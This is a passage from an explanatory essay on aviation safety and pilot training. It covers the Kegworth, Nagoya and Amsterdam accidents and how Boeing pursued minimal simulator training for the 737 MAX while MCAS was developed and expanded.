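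Asking what happens if a pilot forgets a difference between two aircraft is more useful than counting the differences. Lyall and New (2005) took this approach to the 767-400 and 777 in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*. They separated the points where a pilot's error could be critical from those with minor consequences. They addressed the minor ones through procedures and training, and examined the potentially critical ones in a study over time that included video of pilots at work. The method is sensible, but it works only for differences the analysts know about.

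Automation is the hardest case, because pilots may not see any change from a new automatic function until it acts. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee in December 2019 that pilots need training to understand how new automation works, when it is unreliable and how to recover when it fails. She said they should experience the failure in a simulation if the function acts directly on the flight controls. If she is right, pilots can need simulator training for a new version of an aircraft even when it feels almost identical in normal flight.

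## 1989 to 2009: earlier accidents in which pilots had not been taught what changed

Before the two 737 MAX crashes, investigators in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands examined accidents in which an airliner behaved in ways its pilots' training had not covered. At Kegworth in 1989, the pilots had recently moved to a new version of an aircraft they already flew. At Nagoya in 1994 and Amsterdam in 2009, the problem was in the automatic systems of aircraft that were not new to the crews.

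### Kegworth, 1989

The Boeing 737-400 was a longer 737-300 with more powerful engines. British Midland's new 737-400s also had electronic engine displays, which replaced the long mechanical pointer on each dial with a short bar of light that moved around the outside of the scale. The engine vibration gauges were on the smaller of two display panels and had no warning lights. Earlier vibration sensors gave so many false readings that airlines had removed them from several aircraft types, and many pilots had learned to ignore them. The improved system filtered out vibration that did not come from the engine's rotating parts.

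British Midland taught its pilots the differences between the two versions, including the new displays, in one day. Boeing's study guide also covered differences in the air conditioning. The training was roughly Level B in the terms the FAA adopted two years later. The airline had no simulator with the new displays. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official British report, pointed out that a pilot was therefore likely to see abnormal readings on them for the first time in an aircraft with a failing engine. In a March 1988 bulletin, Boeing had told pilots what to do if a vibration gauge read above 4 units, but their courses had given the gauges no special importance.

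On 8 January 1989, a British Midland 737-400 was climbing out of London for Belfast with 126 people on board. The captain had flown the 737-400 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. At 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. The captain asked which engine was at fault, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the shaking began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine.

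The shuddering stopped at once, which convinced both pilots that they had found the fault. The left engine had probably settled because they had just switched off the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power automatically. The left vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. They shut down the healthy right engine. Many passengers and three cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots, even after the captain announced that the right one had failed. The captain later began to review what had happened, but a radio call interrupted him. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway, killing 47 people.

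The captain said afterwards that the air conditioning had also led him to suspect the right engine. He thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. That was a fair assumption on some other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine supplied part of it too. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available, and thought the captain had more likely just accepted the first officer's judgement.

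The official cause was that the crew shut down the wrong engine. They had acted too fast and against their training, but they had also never trained for that combination of shaking, noise and burning smell. Their training met the British regulator's requirements, which did not include simulator practice in recognising engine failures on the new displays. Trimble also found that the new vibration gauges were harder to notice than the old ones, and that the displays seemed to have entered service without thorough testing of how well they informed ordinary airline pilots.

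His team surveyed 120 pilots who had used the displays. Fewer than 10 per cent had found converting to them difficult, but 64 per cent of British Midland's pilots, and 39 per cent of those at other airlines, thought the displays did not draw attention to rapid changes. The pilots answered after the accident, while still getting used to the equipment, so the survey is weak evidence about the design. But it shows that pilots can find an instrument easy to learn in normal flight and still worry about how it would show a failure.

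The engine was a modified version of an earlier one. CFM International, its maker, had changed the fan blades several times. Each time it compared their vibration with test data from the original design, found no significant difference, and did not repeat the full-speed test with strain gauges on the fan. The blade had failed from a vibration that arose only at high power and high altitude. Repeating the test would probably not have revealed it. CFM ran such a test on the ground soon after the accident, for another purpose, and did not recognise the faint signs of the vibration. Two more 737-400s suffered the same kind of blade fracture before further tests identified the problem. Trimble recommended that engine makers measure blade vibration in flight, under all the conditions an engine would meet in service.

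The report's findings and statement of cause do not mention cost or schedule. British Midland began flying the aircraft before it had a matching simulator. A reader could infer that waiting for one would have cost the airline money, but Trimble wrote only that none was available to the airline at the time.

### Nagoya, 1994

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with hinged flaps called elevators along its rear edge. Pushing the control wheel forward moves the elevators to lower the nose. Tilting the whole stabilizer has a stronger and more lasting effect. On the Airbus A300-600R, a pilot could push against the autopilot and move the elevators while the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. If the autopilot was set to climb, it responded to the push by tilting the stabilizer further nose-up. The harder the pilot pushed, the further out of balance the aircraft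 became, and switching off the autopilot did not put the stabilizer back.

Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound a warning whenever the stabilizer moved. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the British regulator asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings. Airbus removed the sound for all flight under autopilot. Pilots could still see wheels turning beside their seats, but these were easy to miss at night.

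Airbus's manual described pushing against the autopilot as a safety feature that let a crew regain control if the autopilot malfunctioned. It also told pilots to disconnect the autopilot immediately if they suspected anything abnormal. The Commission found the manual's explanation of the system unclear. China Airlines had given both pilots classroom, simulator and flight training, but the Commission thought this was not necessarily enough for such a complicated system. It suggested that the captain may have believed he could keep overriding the autopilot because of his earlier experience on the Boeing 747, which would be a case of negative transfer.

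Incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991 had also left aircraft with the stabilizer badly out of position, and the Commission found that Airbus had not given airlines a systematic and sufficient explanation of them. Airbus developed a modification to the flight-control computers that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed on the control wheel above 400 feet during a go-around (an abandoned landing). China Airlines received the notice on 29 July 1993, nine months before the accident. Airbus had classed the change as "Recommended", so the airline judged it not urgent and decided to make it when the computers next needed repair.

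On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines A300-600R was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. Thirteen seconds later one of the pilots, probably hoping to return to the descent path, engaged the autopilots while they were still in go-around mode. The captain told the first officer to push the nose down. While he pushed, the autopilot moved the stabilizer to its full nose-up position. He also tried a switch that would normally have moved the stabilizer back, but it did not work with the autopilot on.

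After half a minute the first officer disconnected the autopilots and reported that he still could not push the nose down. An automatic protection against stalling then increased thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and asked what was the matter. When he tried to climb away, the nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It crashed about 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the United States' accident investigator.

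The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors. It found that the pilots had misunderstood the automatic system and coordinated poorly, and that the captain had taken over too late. It also cited the design of the go-around lever, the missing warning, the unclear manual and the modification that the airline had not made. The Commission added that Airbus had not classed this modification as mandatory and that the French authorities had not promptly ordered it. It recommended better training but warned that routine training could only partly prepare pilots for a complicated system in an emergency. It also asked the French authorities to review the design with Airbus.

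The Commission documented a delay but did not attribute it to money. The only documented reason is that the airline did not think the change urgent. Waiting until the computers needed repair would have spared the airline some extra work, so one can reasonably infer that convenience or cost played a part. A week after the accident, Taiwan's regulator ordered the airline to make the modification promptly. The airline had finished by 7 September 1994, which suggests that it could have done so before April. Whatever the motive for the delay, it concerned the cost or trouble of fixing a known problem, and the Commission found no attempt to avoid retraining.

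### Amsterdam, 2009

The Turkish Airlines aircraft in the Amsterdam accident was an ordinary 737-800, not a new version that the pilots had to learn. The change came during the flight, when a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, gave a false reading and the automation acted on it. The 737-800 has two radio altimeters. The autothrottle, which cuts engine power to idle just before touchdown, took its height from the left one even when the right-hand autopilot, which used the right one, was flying. Pilots' manuals and courses did not make this clear.

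Boeing had known for years that radio altimeters on 737s sometimes gave wrong heights, and airlines, including Turkish Airlines, had the same problem. Boeing and the airlines treated it as a technical nuisance rather than a danger in flight, so pilots heard little about it.

On 25 February 2009, as the aircraft approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the left altimeter showed minus 8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then reduced power as if the aircraft were about to land. The crew had joined the descent path from above and expected to slow down, so the loss of power at first looked normal. HeraldNet's *Boeing altimeter blamed in Turkish 737 crash* also reported that the unusually steep approach may have hidden the power cut from the pilots. Meanwhile the right-hand autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the descent path, and the speed fell. The pilots reacted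 only when the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. According to Lacagnina (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, their response was uncoordinated and they applied full power too late. The aircraft struck the ground about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing four crew members and five passengers.

The Board warned Boeing within a week of the accident. In its final report in May 2010, it blamed a "convergence of circumstances", including the altimeter, how air traffic control directed the approach, and the crew's failure to notice the falling speed or recover after the stall warning.

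The Board had also asked Sidney Dekker, a specialist in human behaviour in accidents who had flown the 737 part-time, to study the crew's actions. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an "automation surprise", in which an automatic system does something its operators do not expect. He also examined "buggy mental models", the mistaken or incomplete pictures of a system that pilots can form from their training. Dekker concluded in his summary that Turkish Airlines' 737 training appeared to be at least as long as the industry standard, and that the evidence did not establish a breakdown in teamwork. If he was right, pilots could complete a normal course without learning the fact about the autothrottle that mattered in this accident.

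Dekker also criticised Boeing's advice after the accident, which he thought amounted to telling crews to distrust the aircraft and "stare harder at it", while leaving in place a design in which a single failure could cause the same trouble. The Board accepted that the altimeter had started the sequence, so the two accounts differ mainly over how much to expect of the pilots once it had failed. Watching the speed is a basic duty on any approach, and the crew had enough information to notice that it was falling. But a fault that slows the aircraft is harder to notice when the crew already expects it to be slowing down.

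Dekker finished his study in July 2009, and pilots were sharing copies online by early 2011, but the Board officially published it only in January 2020, in response to a New York Times investigation. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) summarised that investigation, which reported that comments from American parties, including Boeing and the FAA, had led the Board to leave most of the study out of its final report. The allegation concerns how much these comments changed what the public learned. Commenting was not improper in itself, because international practice allows the country that built an aircraft to comment on a draft accident report.

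The Board's explanation of the crash does not include cost or schedule. Boeing's decision to treat the fault as minor is not evidence that it wanted to avoid the expense of changing the autothrottle on older aircraft. The dispute over Dekker's study bears on a different commercial interest, the manufacturer's interest in how much blame an accident report assigns to it.

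## 2011 to 2016: the 737 MAX is sold on a promise of no simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an A320 with new engines, and promised airlines up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing did not plan to follow. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees that the right answer was probably a new small aeroplane towards the end of the decade, and that customers struggled to see the sense in putting new engines on an existing one.

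American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed Boeing's mind. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a New York Times account in which American's chief executive called Boeing's that spring to warn that he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, half of them neos. It also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on 30 August with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. At the time, the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that an all-new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion.

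Boeing could also offer airlines that already flew the 737 a saving on pilot training that Airbus could not match. An airline with thousands of 737 pilots would have to put each of them through a new type rating if it switched to the A320neo. With the MAX, it could avoid nearly all of that expense, as long as the FAA required little differences training.

### The Southwest contract

Southwest Airlines, which had built its business on the 737, ordered the MAX in December 2011. Boeing agreed to pay the airline $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing also agreed to cover direct training expenses beyond 10 hours if the FAA required more than 10 hours of training or any simulator work. Southwest described these terms in a 2019 letter to the committee.

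The House Transportation Committee concluded that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. By the committee's count, in October 2019 Southwest had 34 grounded MAXs, 246 on firm order and options on 115 more, a total of 395 aircraft at $1 million each. This is an upper estimate, because Southwest might never have used the options. Without them the figure is $280 million. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, used $300 million at a hearing reprinted in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

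These figures assume that a simulator requirement would have triggered the payment for each aircraft, which is uncertain. A pilot who has finished a simulator session can fly both versions, so Boeing could have argued that it owed the money only if the pilots remained split into two groups. But the clause covered "any reason", and training Southwest's pilots could have taken many months.

Boeing could have afforded the payment. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so $1 million would have taken roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the profit. But other airlines might have wanted compensation too. Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX programme's general manager, told the committee's staff that a higher training level would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service because of a lack of simulators, and that having to compensate the airlines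 would have been the larger effect.

Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said they had no part in negotiating the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. Leverkuhn joined the programme only in April 2013, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Interview of Keith Leverkuhn* (2020). But his job included the programme's financial performance, so it is surprising that he knew so little about a liability of this size.

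### Level B becomes a design objective

Teal described Level B training as a "design objective". He said the FAA would decide the level, but Boeing expected Level B if it followed its own design process. In May 2013 he wrote to senior engineers that the differences between the two versions must require no more than 16 hours of Level B training. The threats he listed included the rules on cockpit alerts and an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS. In a presentation that September, Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who dealt with the FAA on training, listed Level B among the programme's "Ground Rules".

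Boeing was meanwhile presenting the objective to customers as if the FAA had nearly settled it. In March 2014 it showed Ethiopian Airlines a slide that limited the training to Level B, with a small note that this depended on certification. Ten days later a senior employee objected to some proposed new cockpit alerts because Boeing had already told all its customers that Level B would be the maximum. On 11 July 2014, in a press release announcing its choice of supplier for MAX simulators, Boeing said without any caveat that pilots qualified on the NG would not need a simulator course. The FAA decided the question two years later.

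A training target set this early affects which features engineers can add. It may have kept synthetic airspeed, a speed that computers calculate from other measurements to check the ordinary sensors, off the MAX. A Boeing engineer raised concerns about its absence. The House committee found that the no-simulator directive had limited features of this kind, but it wrote only that synthetic airspeed "may have" endangered the training goal, and it also cited cost. It is therefore hard to tell whether the training target alone would have kept the system out.

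Boeing did add another feature, the roll command alerting system, and worked to keep its training at Level B. The system tells a pilot which way to roll when the aircraft banks too steeply, and warns when the autopilot is running out of roll control. In July 2014, while discussing the related checklists, Forkner advised a colleague to choose the approach that put Level B at least risk and to present one technique as basic and intuitive. The colleague worried it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into". In November 2015 he called failing to get Level B for this system "a planet-killer for the MAX".

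The same concern may have influenced a dispute over the rudder cables, which debris from a bursting engine could cut during take-off. FAA specialists wanted better protection. Boeing studied eight designs and rejected them all. The specialists thought several were practical, but noted that four might raise a training issue, and suspected that Boeing mainly wanted to keep the same type rating. Airbus resisted similar changes to the A320neo, also arguing that they were impractical and would add little safety. So Boeing had ordinary engineering and cost reasons to resist, even if training also played a part.

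### The crew-alerting exception

The most expensive threat to Level B was 14 CFR 25.1322, the rule on cockpit warnings. Its current version requires that urgent alerts reach pilots through at least two senses and that designers prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Boeing's other airliners met such standards with an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS), which shows faults as written messages on a central screen in order of urgency. The 737 still relied on warning lights, and pilots had to look at an overhead panel for details.

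In July 2012 the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change under the changed product rule, so Boeing needed an exception to keep the old warnings. In a presentation dated 14 June 2012, a Boeing employee had already warned that full compliance would mean considerable cost, a risk to the schedule and a significant effect on pilot training. The presentation set out a plan to argue that compliance was impractical. The team would need help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and agreement from Boeing's authorized representatives, the company employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

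The Seattle Times, which reviewed the submission to the FAA, reported that Boeing began with the 737's long service record. By 2011 the family had made 213 million departures, 42 million of them by the NG. In the previous ten years poor alerting had played a part in three fatal 737 accidents:

- **Helios Airways, 2005:** the pilots mistook a cabin-pressure warning for a different alert with the same sound, and 121 people died.
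- **Aeroflot-Nord, 2008:** the captain rolled the wrong way after a bank-angle warning, and 88 people died.
- **Turkish Airlines, 2009:** at Amsterdam, the crew noticed the falling airspeed too late.

Boeing said it had fixed the problem in each case, with a new light, a spoken roll instruction, and a spoken low-speed warning, and therefore saw no reason to expect a worse record from the MAX. The roll instruction closely matches the alert that Forkner was then struggling to keep at Level B. Boeing was citing this improvement as evidence that the old cockpit was safe enough, while the training for it threatened the promise of no simulator training. The FAA did not order airlines to install the Aeroflot-Nord and Turkish fixes on older 737s, though American carriers did so voluntarily.

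Boeing also argued that about 6,400 737s already used the existing alerts and that MAXs would not outnumber older versions until around 2030. It said pilots would move between the two for years, and different alerts might confuse them. It estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars, including the redesign and new training and documents for a system that 75,000 pilots used. In April 2014 the FAA agreed that the safety benefit did not justify the cost and excused the MAX from four clauses of the rule. Because Boeing had asked for an exception under the changed product rule rather than a formal exemption, the FAA did not have to publish the request or invite comments.

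A rough calculation shows how much depended on the $10 billion. Suppose that:

- airlines fly 3,600 MAXs, about the number on order in 2017, five times a day for 30 years;
- poor alerting would cause one fatal accident in 42 million departures, which is the NG's record if only the Amsterdam crash counts;
- full compliance would prevent all of these accidents;
- each would kill 150 people, and preventing a death is worth $9 million, about the figure that US transport officials then used.

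The fleet would make 6.6 million departures a year and have between four and five such accidents in 30 years. Preventing them would be worth about $6.3 billion, so the exception looks reasonable if following the rule would cost $10 billion, but not if it would cost $5 billion. These assumptions favour the rule, because Boeing's fixes should already have removed some of the danger. The accident rate is also very uncertain, because it is based on one accident. The FAA needed a reliable cost estimate to make this judgement, and only Boeing could produce one.

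In March 2022 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reviewed the decision in a report the FAA commissioned. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10* (2022) describes its findings. MITRE called the exception "inherently flawed". It pointed out that $10 billion could pay for developing a new aeroplane, and concluded that the FAA could not effectively evaluate the estimate. It also thought Boeing had only patched the old warning system after each accident instead of adopting the better one it was installing elsewhere.

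MITRE also linked the exception to the two MAX crashes. It argued that a modern alerting system would have required simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have lost its main reason to limit what it disclosed about MCAS, and that engineers or pilots might then have found the flaw in MCAS. The claim about training is persuasive, because Boeing had said that EICAS would have a major effect on the training level. The claim about finding the flaw is more speculative, since a simulator course could have concentrated on the new alerts and left MCAS out. MITRE found no evidence that derivatives in general had been less safe than aircraft with new certificates.

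An FAA safety engineer who spoke anonymously to The Seattle Times was more sympathetic to Boeing. He agreed that safety should not depend on fixing problems after fatal accidents, but did not think that avoiding a huge change for a small gain was "a totally invalid argument."

### The FAA's training group disagrees

In April 2015 an employee of Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, asked the FAA whether it had agreed to the training that Boeing was advertising. The FAA had not agreed to it. In an internal memo on 10 May, reprinted in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record, the Seattle office of the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) disagreed with Boeing's plan to prepare NG pilots for the MAX without a simulator or any other hands-on trainer. The office listed six systems that might need more than a computer lesson.

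| System | What it does | Training the AEG expected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lift control | Uses the spoilers, panels on top of the wing, to help a pilot land if the elevator jams | Full flight simulator |
| Landing attitude modifier | Protects the MAX's longer nose gear during landing | Full flight simulator, because the pilot's view in take-off and landing would change |
| Roll command alerting system | Warns of steep banks and of an autopilot near its limit | Possibly a simulator |
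| New display screens | Move some alerts and indicators to new places | Possibly a training device |
| Fly-by-wire spoilers | Control the spoilers electronically | Depends on whether handling changes |
| Environmental control system | Controls cabin air electronically and adds crew alerts | Some extra training |

MCAS was not on the list. Boeing had presented it to the AEG as an addition to an existing system.

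The table also shows that meeting modern rules could conflict with keeping training minimal. The FAA's certification staff had required direct lift control so that the MAX would meet current standards, and the AEG now thought this feature would require simulator training for every pilot. According to the memo, Boeing had argued with the certification staff for three years that it could not meet the latest rules because of their effect on crew training. The AEG added that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers.

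Boeing also tried to reduce the differences between the NG and the MAX by changing the NG used for comparison. It was certifying some of the MAX's new systems as optional equipment on the NG, and proposed using an NG with those systems as the base aircraft. A pilot who already knew the systems would have less to learn. The AEG objected that this modified NG did not represent most of the NGs in service.

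The group would not commit before its tests. It planned to use six NG pilots in each of two tests, the T2 handling comparison and the T3 test of Boeing's course, and said a simulator would automatically be necessary if the MAX felt different to the T2 pilots. Forkner had already complained about the wait. In February 2015 he asked Leverkuhn and Teal to intervene with the AEG, writing that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators.

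Teal met the AEG in the middle of that year. In the House Transportation Committee's *Interview of Michael T. Teal* (2020), he recalled hearing that direct lift control might push the training above Level B, but said his technical experts told him it fell "squarely" within that level. He described the meeting as cordial and said he left confident that the AEG was following its process. He also said that a level higher than B "was never really a concern". His 2013 email and Forkner's plea show that people on the programme were concerned, though Teal may have thought his experts had settled the matter.

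After flight tests in 2016, the AEG's board wrote to Boeing on 17 August that Level B training would be enough, with no simulator training required for any of the six systems. By then, the House committee reported, the FAA believed that Boeing had resolved the agency's concerns. The tests gave the AEG better evidence about how the aircraft flew than it had when it wrote the 2015 memo, which was a forecast. But the AEG did not know that Boeing had greatly increased MCAS's power in March 2016, so its evaluation did not cover the change that mattered most. The approved course took about two hours, an eighth of the limit Teal had set.

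### The managers' defence

Leverkuhn and Teal said avoiding simulator training was a matter of safety, not money, because pilots who fly both versions on the same day are safer if the two behave alike. Teal also said that if a regulator had demanded more training, it would have meant Boeing had failed to build a safe aeroplane.

Part of this defence holds up. The FAA also believed that pilots who fly more than one model are safer when the models are similar, and Boeing had made the same argument about cockpit alerts in its submission. Leverkuhn also said that Boeing, like the FAA, had given up on letting pilots switch freely between the MAX and the 737 Classic, the generation before the NG, because the differences were too great. The 2015 memo confirms that Boeing compared the MAX only with the NG, even though Southwest and Alaska Airlines were still flying older 737s. A company interested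 only in cheaper training would have had reason to include those older models.

The internal documents point to money more often. The House committee published extracts from the 2012 presentation on alerting, and they concern cost, schedule and training. In 2015 Forkner warned about a shortage of simulators, not about confused pilots. The committee's Democratic staff chose which documents to quote, so the selection may not be representative, but the quotations are real.

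Similar aircraft and short training are also separate goals. Boeing could have made the two cockpits as alike as possible and still welcomed an airline's wish for a simulator session, so the safety argument does not explain why it resisted simulator training. In March 2017, Forkner wrote that Boeing would go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require it. In June he told an airline that was considering simulator training that it would be burdensome, and in December he boasted to a colleague that talking a customer out of extra training saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

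Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not known about them, and Forkner reported to a different part of the company. But in September 2016, a month after the FAA's decision, Boeing gave Forkner's team a service award for its part in developing the Level B training.

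## 2012 to 2017: how MCAS grew and who was told

MCAS began as a small fix for a handling problem that airline pilots were unlikely to encounter. In 2015 the FAA's training group still had little reason to worry about it. Over the following year Boeing made it much more powerful, and the training group did not find out until after the first crash.

### Why the MAX needed it

The 737 sits low to the ground because passengers in the 1960s mostly boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the ground clearance of the NG's engines at 17 inches, compared with 29 inches on the 757. The MAX's engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

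This changed how the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing produces more lift as this angle increases, until the airflow separates from the wing and it stalls. At high angles, the MAX's engine casings produce some lift ahead of the wing, which raises the nose, and adding thrust raises it further. The aircraft tended to pitch up when it was already close to a stall.

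The problem appeared in the high-speed wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre that the U.S. Department of Justice describes as a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60 to 80 per cent of the speed of sound). Passenger flights should never include one, but a new aircraft must handle it smoothly to win approval. As pilots pulled back on the MAX's control column, they felt less resistance, which is dangerous near a stall because it makes it easy to pull too far.

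Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so its engineers turned to software called MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the turn, which made the column feel normal again.

Boeing had already put a function called MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767. The tanker's version uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power. Pilots can also stop it by pulling back on the column. The version eventually certified on the MAX had none of these safeguards.

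### The 2012 simulator test

Boeing had to assess the danger of MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not. In 2012 its pilots tested this in a simulator during wind-up turns. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motors, and judged the result "catastrophic" because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

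On 1 November an engineer emailed the pilots to ask how Boeing should rate the failure. It could be "hazardous" if pilots who knew the system and had trained for it would respond quickly enough, or "catastrophic" if Boeing assumed that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the pilot who had reacted faster replied that more analysis was needed.

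Under FAA guidance, no single faulty part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, meaning one expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic rating would therefore have made it very hard to run MCAS from one sensor. In an internal document, Boeing rated an MCAS failure in a wind-up turn as hazardous, provided that pilots had training to recognise a runaway stabilizer and worked as a team. Aviation Week reported that Boeing eventually placed an MCAS failure in the milder "major" category, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

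The result was a good reason to test more pilots, but Boeing instead kept the four-second assumption. Two pilots are far too few to show how often a crew would be slow, and a wind-up turn is a harsher setting than a normal climb. But these were professional test pilots in a study of this failure, whereas an airline crew would meet it without warning.

That assumption was consistent with the FAA's own guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that examined the MAX in 2019, found no studies to support the guidance. The NTSB noted that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off several other cockpit warnings at once. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to a moving stabilizer, but not while all of those warnings were active.

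Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of its internal requirements for MCAS. At least four authorized representatives worked on these documents or received copies. Boeing could find no record that anyone had given the documents to the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so. Leverkuhn and Teal told the committee's staff that they had not known about the result.

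### The 2013 plan for the name

On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees opened an item in a compliance database about the name MCAS. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," one of them wrote, because each one meant changes to flight manuals, maintenance manuals and training. The suggested remedy was to look into dropping the name and describing the function as "revised speed trim".

The group settled on a less drastic plan, which an employee summarised in an email on 7 June. Staff would keep using "MCAS" inside the company but describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The stated concern was that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Employees also agreed to keep a briefing for European regulators consistent with this description. They asked an authorized representative whether the plan was acceptable, and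 the representative agreed to it. This approval is the most troubling part of the episode, because authorized representatives are supposed to protect the FAA's interests.

The new label was accurate but incomplete. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2020) confirmed that MCAS is part of the speed trim system, which the NG also has. When a pilot is flying by hand and the aircraft drifts from the speed for which it is balanced, speed trim moves the stabilizer automatically. 737 pilots are therefore used to seeing the trim wheels turn on their own.

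| | Speed trim | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **What sets it off** | A change of speed | A high angle of attack |
| **What it is for** | Keeping the aircraft steady at its chosen speed | Making the column feel heavier near a stall |
| **On earlier 737s?** | Yes, on the NG | No |

The label did not reflect these differences. Indonesian investigators later added that MCAS moves the stabilizer faster, and that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim. A pilot who makes that mistake has a reason to ignore the moving trim wheels when they matter most. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered MCAS novel enough to need highlighting to the FAA's technical staff, even though the tanker already had a version of it. It noted that Boeing was using the stabilizer, which normally balances the aircraft, to change how the column felt.

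Treating MCAS as part of speed trim also removed the one place where its name might have appeared in the cockpit. A November 2012 design memo showed a mock-up of a warning light for an MCAS failure, but Boeing dropped the light because the existing speed trim light would cover the same fault. In notes from a May 2014 meeting, an employee wrote that a failure with a warning would count as minor and one without a warning as major, but asked what a crew would do about it anyway.

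In September 2020 a Boeing lawyer wrote to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the company had not hidden MCAS. The lawyer said employees had repeatedly mentioned it by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had described MCAS as new in some of its papers for the FAA. No senior managers attended the 2013 meeting, and Teal said he had not known about it. Boeing did not conceal that MCAS existed, but the employees wrote that they preferred to downplay it because of cost, certification and training.

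The description's effect on the FAA's actions is harder to establish. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing mentioned the software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other changes. FAA and Boeing staff produced 88 issue papers, the formal documents they use to work through unusual or disputed design features, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

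The FAA shares the blame, since its staff could have asked more about a function that some of their papers described as new. But its procedures left much to the manufacturer. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found FAA certification inadequate for assessing new systems on updated versions of old aircraft.

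### The redesign of March 2016

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speeds. Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this, and the programme's leaders approved the change at a meeting in Everett, Washington, on 30 March.

| | First design | March 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed range** | About Mach 0.6–0.8 | About Mach 0.2–0.8 |
| **Largest stabilizer movement per activation** | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
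| **Triggers** | High angle of attack and high G-force (the load from a tight turn) | High angle of attack |
| **Angle-of-attack sensors** | One at a time | One at a time |
| **Repeat activation** | Unclear | Yes, five seconds after the pilot releases the electric trim switch, if the reading stays high |

MCAS needed a larger movement in slow flight because the force of the air on the tail varies roughly with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the same tilt has about a quarter of the effect, so MCAS needed about four times the movement to do the same job. But a tilt that suits slow flight has a much stronger effect once the aircraft speeds up, as it does in a dive.

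Without the G-force condition, one false angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate MCAS. The first design would not have activated if the sensor had failed in straight flight, because the load on the aircraft would have been normal. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

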